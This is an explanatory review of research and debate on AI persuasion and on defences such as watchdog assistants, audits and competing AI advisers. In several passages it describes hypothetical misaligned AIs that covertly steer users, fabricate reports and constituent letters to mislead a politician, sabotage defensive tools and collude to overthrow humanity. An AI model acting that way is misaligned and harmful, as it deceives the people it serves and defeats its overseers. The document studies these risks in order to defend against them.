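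The company that provides an assistant may also have its own reasons to steer people. Gwern argues that advertising and subscriptions give chatbot companies interests that conflict with their users'. Labeling sponsored products may not solve this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an AI was steering them toward sponsored products. Marking the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

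A disloyal assistant may have fewer opportunities to influence its user in politics than in shopping. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This had little effect, because suitable openings were rare. A single conversation of open persuasion at the end had a large effect. But an assistant that screens messages would not have to wait for an opening, because its user would ask it to judge every political message she received.

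One remedy is for someone other than the chatbot's maker to check it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their watchdog on a model with public weights so that an independent group could run it. Meta, which depends on advertising, relies on outside inspection instead. It records every version of Scam Alert's model in a public log before release, and the user's phone refuses any version not in the log. This would prevent Meta from secretly giving one person a different model, but not from giving everyone a poor one.

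The people who most need an assistant may not have one. Gwern thinks a good "guardian angel" assistant would have cost more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026. He would sell it first to chief executives and researchers, and expects the price to fall. In the meantime, manipulators could concentrate on everyone else. If half of all readers had an assistant that stopped 90% of manipulative messages, the other half would receive ten of every eleven that got through. Unprotected readers would still benefit slightly, because manipulators would earn less per message and fewer people would take up manipulation.

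Free tools narrow this gap only if people use them. In 2026, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance reported that 96% of people in Taiwan take at least one step to check suspicious messages, and that some ask ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. But those people already suspect the message they are checking. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of people offered the lie detector's verdict asked to buy it for 5 pence, although following it would have raised the expected bonus of someone who was guessing by about 8 pence. Scam Alert stays off until the user turns it on. Turning such tools on by default would protect people who, like most of Zhu and Molnar's readers, do not think to be suspicious.

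## Would these defences hold against a persuader more capable than people?

People have always tried to manipulate one another, and those who gave in too easily probably left fewer descendants. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes therefore expected evolution to have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to quickly talk someone into an important action. Deliberate searches for such methods have mostly failed. She gives the example of MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research, but doubts that the agency ran it well. People also seem hard to persuade in ordinary politics, since only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017.

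But evolution could prepare people only for the manipulators their ancestors met, and none of those could practise on millions of people and learn from every result. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute practice conversations, if a developer paid people $20 an hour to talk with an AI and then report their opinions. Her argument also applies only to persuaders people don't trust. Anyone who refused to believe friends and relatives would have missed a lot of useful information, so people are probably much more open to persuasion by those they trust.

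Vitalik Buterin thinks people should face a super-persuader with help from a slightly weaker AI that analyses its messages. His essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, superintelligent AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, win the trust of business and political leaders, and kill nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that equipping key decision-makers with AI analysers may be enough, because everything important in the scenario happens within about one election cycle, and many of these people already consult several AIs.

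A weaker AI can help guard users against a more capable manipulator. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, a weak AI warden protected users nearly as well as one that was as capable as the manipulator. But those manipulators were ordinary 2026 models, and nobody can yet run the test with a superintelligent one.

### Trust that an AI earns

A persuader could get past all these defences by being useful. If an assistant has been right for months, people have good reason to believe what it tells them instead of discounting it.

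*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical politician who ignores her AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, then learns to listen to it after her state spends $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report finds his past suggestions misguided, and she receives constituent letters demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. She doesn't know that AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

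A person can be misled by a disloyal AI adviser without being gullible. Suppose a new adviser is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and one in ten competent advisers is disloyal. A disloyal adviser gives good advice until the one decision it targets, when it always gives bad advice.

| | Before any advice | After 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is incompetent (right half the time) | 50% | 0% |
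| Adviser is competent and loyal (right 95% of the time) | 45% | 90% |
| Adviser is competent and disloyal | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of good advice on the crucial decision | 68% | 86% |

The 20 correct answers show that the adviser is competent, but not whether it is loyal, because loyal and disloyal advisers have behaved identically, which is another case of pooling. The chance that the adviser is disloyal has doubled, since an incompetent one could not have answered all 20 correctly. Yet the politician is right to trust its advice on the crucial decision more than she did at the start. A longer record of good advice wouldn't help her. She would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests of what the adviser does when it believes the crucial decision has come.

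People may not need to see a good record before they trust an AI adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 hard reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI adviser and then answer those five again. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive.

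Participants tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start and to lose trust only when they saw it make mistakes. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. An AI may therefore keep people's trust as long as they don't catch it being wrong. A good record also protected an adviser that later misled people. In the first experiment, 24 students had an adviser that had been right whenever it mattered until the last question, when it argued for a false answer. It still persuaded them more than chance would predict.

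Questioning an AI adviser about its own answers may not help much. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. The article recommends checking answers outside the conversation and using separate AI systems as judges.

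### A stranger, a companion and an assistant

Barnes considered three ways in which an AI might become highly persuasive, and in 2021 she gave each a rough probability.

| Case | What would count as success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | People know that the AI may be lying and can talk with it for as long as they like. Half come to trust it above other sources for at least the next few days. | 15% |
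| Companion | After some months, half of users have an emotional bond with an AI that influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
| Assistant | Half of users expect better advice from the AI than from friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter much of their information. | 30% |

She was estimating the chance that each would become possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She called her estimates "very made-up numbers". They are now mainly of historical interest, but companions and assistants have advanced enough to compare with what she imagined.

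In her pessimistic scenario for 2026, nearly all teenagers would have tried an AI companion and 30% of young single people would talk with one regularly. Her optimistic scenario had about 5% of the population using romantic chatbots. The pessimistic scenario now looks closer to reality. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Some of them may rarely use it, and about 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Almost half of American children aged 9 to 12 have also tried a chatbot or an AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

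People can also get used to a new chatbot quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, the participants saw it much as they saw their own companions. These findings show how common and familiar companions are, but not whether a companion changes its user's opinions as a partner would.

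Assistants have come closer to Barnes's description. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They came to feel closer to it, rate it as more competent and be readier to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends or experts. Closeness and perceived competence rose no faster among people whose AI knew personal details about them. Repeated use seems to have been enough to produce these changes, but everyone in the study used an AI, so taking part might explain some of the effect.

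Trust in an assistant doesn't automatically give it political influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, users' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the month before the covert persuasion began. Eight weeks of covert persuasion then shifted their attitudes to universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation with open persuasion. In a hypothetical referendum on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

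Forty percent of people who used the persuasive version never saw it mention basic income. But a lack of chances to raise the subject cannot explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did see it mentioned was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The remarks on basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. A more capable AI might fit its arguments into the conversation better. The experimenters also relied on instructions alone, whereas a determined company could train its model to persuade.

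### Would anyone have a loyal AI?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong that July and disputed much of it. In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain wrongly believes it has. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has AI that might compete, but that AI is also disloyal, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyst anyway. Someone might learn how to build a loyal AI in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's systems could be working against them.

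Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's creators, pointed out that the disloyal AIs would also have to stop people from finding a reliable test of loyalty. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that an AI only somewhat smarter than people might struggle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, in which users develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots. AI may already have some of the necessary skill. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, although belief in a conspiracy theory is usually much easier to change than a psychotic delusion. But someone would have to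 pay for such a service, find the people who need it and get them to use it, and a person absorbed in one chatbot may not want to hear from another. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest as a warning that defences can arrive late even when the technology is nearly ready.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic objection. If the best AIs are all allied against people, people will have to ask those same AIs to build their defences. The AIs could fail to deliver the one tool that would stop them, or make a poor version of it. Even having hundreds of competing companies might not solve this, he argued, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

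Tom Davidson, who also studies risks from advanced AI, replied that such sabotage might be detectable. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI of holding back and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and that the company isn't making most of them, but that this hasn't convinced the public that it is malicious. An AI that neglected the most useful defences could similarly seem just to have different priorities.

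Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought a company's staff would have much more power over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. If all the staff wanted defences, he thought, their pressure would be more like that of the government and most of society combined on OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

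Davidson's test can work only for ideas that human experts also have. It is fairly promising for defensive assistants because people already know their basic design. A company could also test any assistant, whoever built it, against human manipulators and older models. But an assistant could pass every such test and still give no warning when the manipulator was its ally.

### Several developers, and how far apart they are

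A second AI protects its user only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Suppose each company's AI has a 30% chance of being disloyal. If the failures are independent, three companies' AIs will all be disloyal only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared training method makes every AI disloyal, and that otherwise each AI independently has a 12.5% chance of being disloyal. Any one AI still has a 30% chance of being disloyal, but all three are disloyal 20.2% of the time, and adding more companies could not bring that below 20%. Buterin's plan needs companies with truly different methods, and Demski objects that they would not have them.

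Disloyal AIs might also betray one another. Finnveden expected several disloyal superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson thought any one of them could instead report the others in return for a reward, which people could guarantee through the courts. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough, even if doing so would save them. People might also be unable to tell which AI was being truthful. The plan can work only while people can still check at least some of the evidence.

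Kokotajlo and Buterin mostly agree that defences are unlikely to hold if one developer gets far ahead. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic if nobody else is "at least somewhat keeping up". Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead would be too much once AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI loyal to delay a company by more than that.

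Davidson replied that six months matters little when building weapons and physical defences takes years. This is a better answer for bioweapons than for persuasion, which needs no factories. A company can replace the model behind a familiar chatbot overnight, and users' trust in the old model carries over to the new one. Another commenter suggested that the gap was small in 2025, noting that three companies had released models within three months of one another that all began to make progress on the same hard reasoning test. The gap between released models may still understate the gap between unreleased ones.

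The speed of change matters for audiences as well as developers. Suppose people need four months to notice a new kind of manipulation and learn to discount it. If a new kind appears every two years, they are exposed for a sixth of the time. If one appears every three months, the next arrives before they have learned to discount the last. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, but they faced a single change that anyone reading fifty proposals could notice. Buterin says his arguments become more compelling the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that more time would leave more room for defences.

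The evolutionary argument is unusual because it doesn't depend on assumptions about rival developers or on audiences learning anything new. But the defences it describes protect people only from strangers, and only to the extent that an AI's methods resemble those of human manipulators.

### Voters and officials

A persuader who wants to change millions of minds has to send messages that millions of people can compare. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it. Subtler persuasion can also raise suspicion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. Outside auditors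 could look for such persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. If they warned the public, even people who had noticed nothing could start to discount what the chatbot told them.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a debate about whether this kind of reaction would be enough. One side argued that society adapts to manipulation and pushes back, unlike a computer, which can be hacked in a moment. The other replied that an AI wouldn't need to persuade society, since some human dictators began with only a small following. It could help several ambitious people seek power and concentrate on those who made progress. According to the essay, the heads of AI companies would be obvious first targets because their products reach so many people and write so much of the world's software.

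An official who relies on one AI lacks most of the protection that voters have. She asks for its opinion, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade her. Outsiders can't compare its answers, because the answers concern confidential papers and her colleagues. She also gets little feedback. If she dismisses a loyal adviser on the AI's advice, she will never see what he would have done, like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who never learned the correct answers. And if rivals get better results by trusting their AIs, her caution will put her at a disadvantage.

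A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* thought persuasive AI advisers were probably no more dangerous than human experts. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and some have political biases, yet democracies have survived them. He expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless decision-makers could no longer understand the issues even with the help of advisers on opposing sides. The essay's reply is that an AI would also summarise documents, filter messages and influence an official's staff, while a biased human expert can rarely do all of these.

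The number of independent sources a listener has therefore matters. Suppose the politician in the essay's example starts out 20% sure that her adviser is undermining her, and each of four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the pieces are independent, she should end up 95% sure. If all four are one AI's claim in different forms, she has only one piece of evidence and should be 43% sure. A few colleagues who do their own reading without that AI could keep her from dismissing a loyal adviser.

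Officials are already passing on AI's mistakes. Another commenter described how British police had banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because of an earlier visit by the team that AI had made up. The local police chief resigned. Anyone could check whether the visit had taken place, but a claim about an adviser's motives can't be checked that way.

The essay suggests that governments avoid giving all copies of an AI a large shared memory, which would make it easier for the copies to coordinate, and place competing AIs where they can catch one another's lies. Buterin's plan to equip decision-makers first could help in the same way if the AI analysts come from different developers and officials can test their loyalty. Otherwise, an official would trust a disloyal analyst from the start, because she adopted it for her own protection.
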